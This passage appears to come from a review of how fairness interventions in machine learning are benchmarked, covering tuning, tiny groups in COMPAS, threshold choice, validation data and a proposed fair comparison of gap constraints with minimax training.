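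Tuning can matter as much as the method. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) tuned the optimiser, learning rate, weight decay and other settings separately for each method and dataset. It reports accuracy gaps, worst-group accuracy, demographic parity and equalized odds. Choices such as the optimiser consistently affected the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, yet many earlier studies had used the same settings for every method and dataset.

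*Where to Intervene?* (2026) found less sensitivity to tuning on synthetic tabular data designed to protect privacy. Training-time methods improved fairness modestly and inconsistently, and trying 25 combinations of settings for each method changed little. However, this search kept the fairness tolerances fixed, and those settings are the most likely to move a method along its trade-off curve. Delaney and colleagues report that, in a medical imaging benchmark by Zong and colleagues, the leading training-time methods did not significantly improve on ordinary training.

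Very small groups can determine both the largest gap and the worst-group accuracy. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), a boosted-tree model on COMPAS had an equalized-odds gap of 1.000, the largest possible. Excluding groups with fewer than 30 test records, which together contained 8 of the 1,235 people in the test set, reduced the gap to 0.296. After the same exclusion, a demographic parity constraint narrowed the gap in selection rates for all six models tested on COMPAS and US census data.

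The decision threshold can also distort a comparison. Tomar chose thresholds for one method to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, while the other methods used their default thresholds. That method lost 13.3 points of accuracy in the worst group but only 3.2 points of balanced accuracy, so judging it by plain accuracy would have exaggerated the harm.

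A constraint's effect also depends on which data it uses. Delaney and colleagues trained a decision tree on the Adult dataset that fitted its training data perfectly, so the training gap in true positive rates was zero and a constraint on those data had no effect. On test data, the gap was 8.8 percentage points. Choosing thresholds on validation data reduced it to 1.1 points and left accuracy at 81%. An experiment that lets only one method use validation data therefore compares the data as well as the objectives.

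A fair comparison of gap constraints with minimax training would give both methods the same type of model, features, groups and tuning budget. It would also test them on the same held-out data and give them the same access to the sensitive attribute when making decisions. If minimax training minimises the largest group risk, the constraint should limit gaps in group risk, not in selection rates. Cruz and Hardt's "unprocessing" could show whether one method did better only because its underlying scores were better.

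The test should also vary the tolerance of the constraint and the cap on group risk, because a single setting of each may give up different amounts of accuracy. One could then compare the two methods' worst-group risk and gap at the same overall accuracy, using the same random splits. Delaney and colleagues' CelebA experiment comes closest to this design, but they report only one setting for each objective and no spread across runs.
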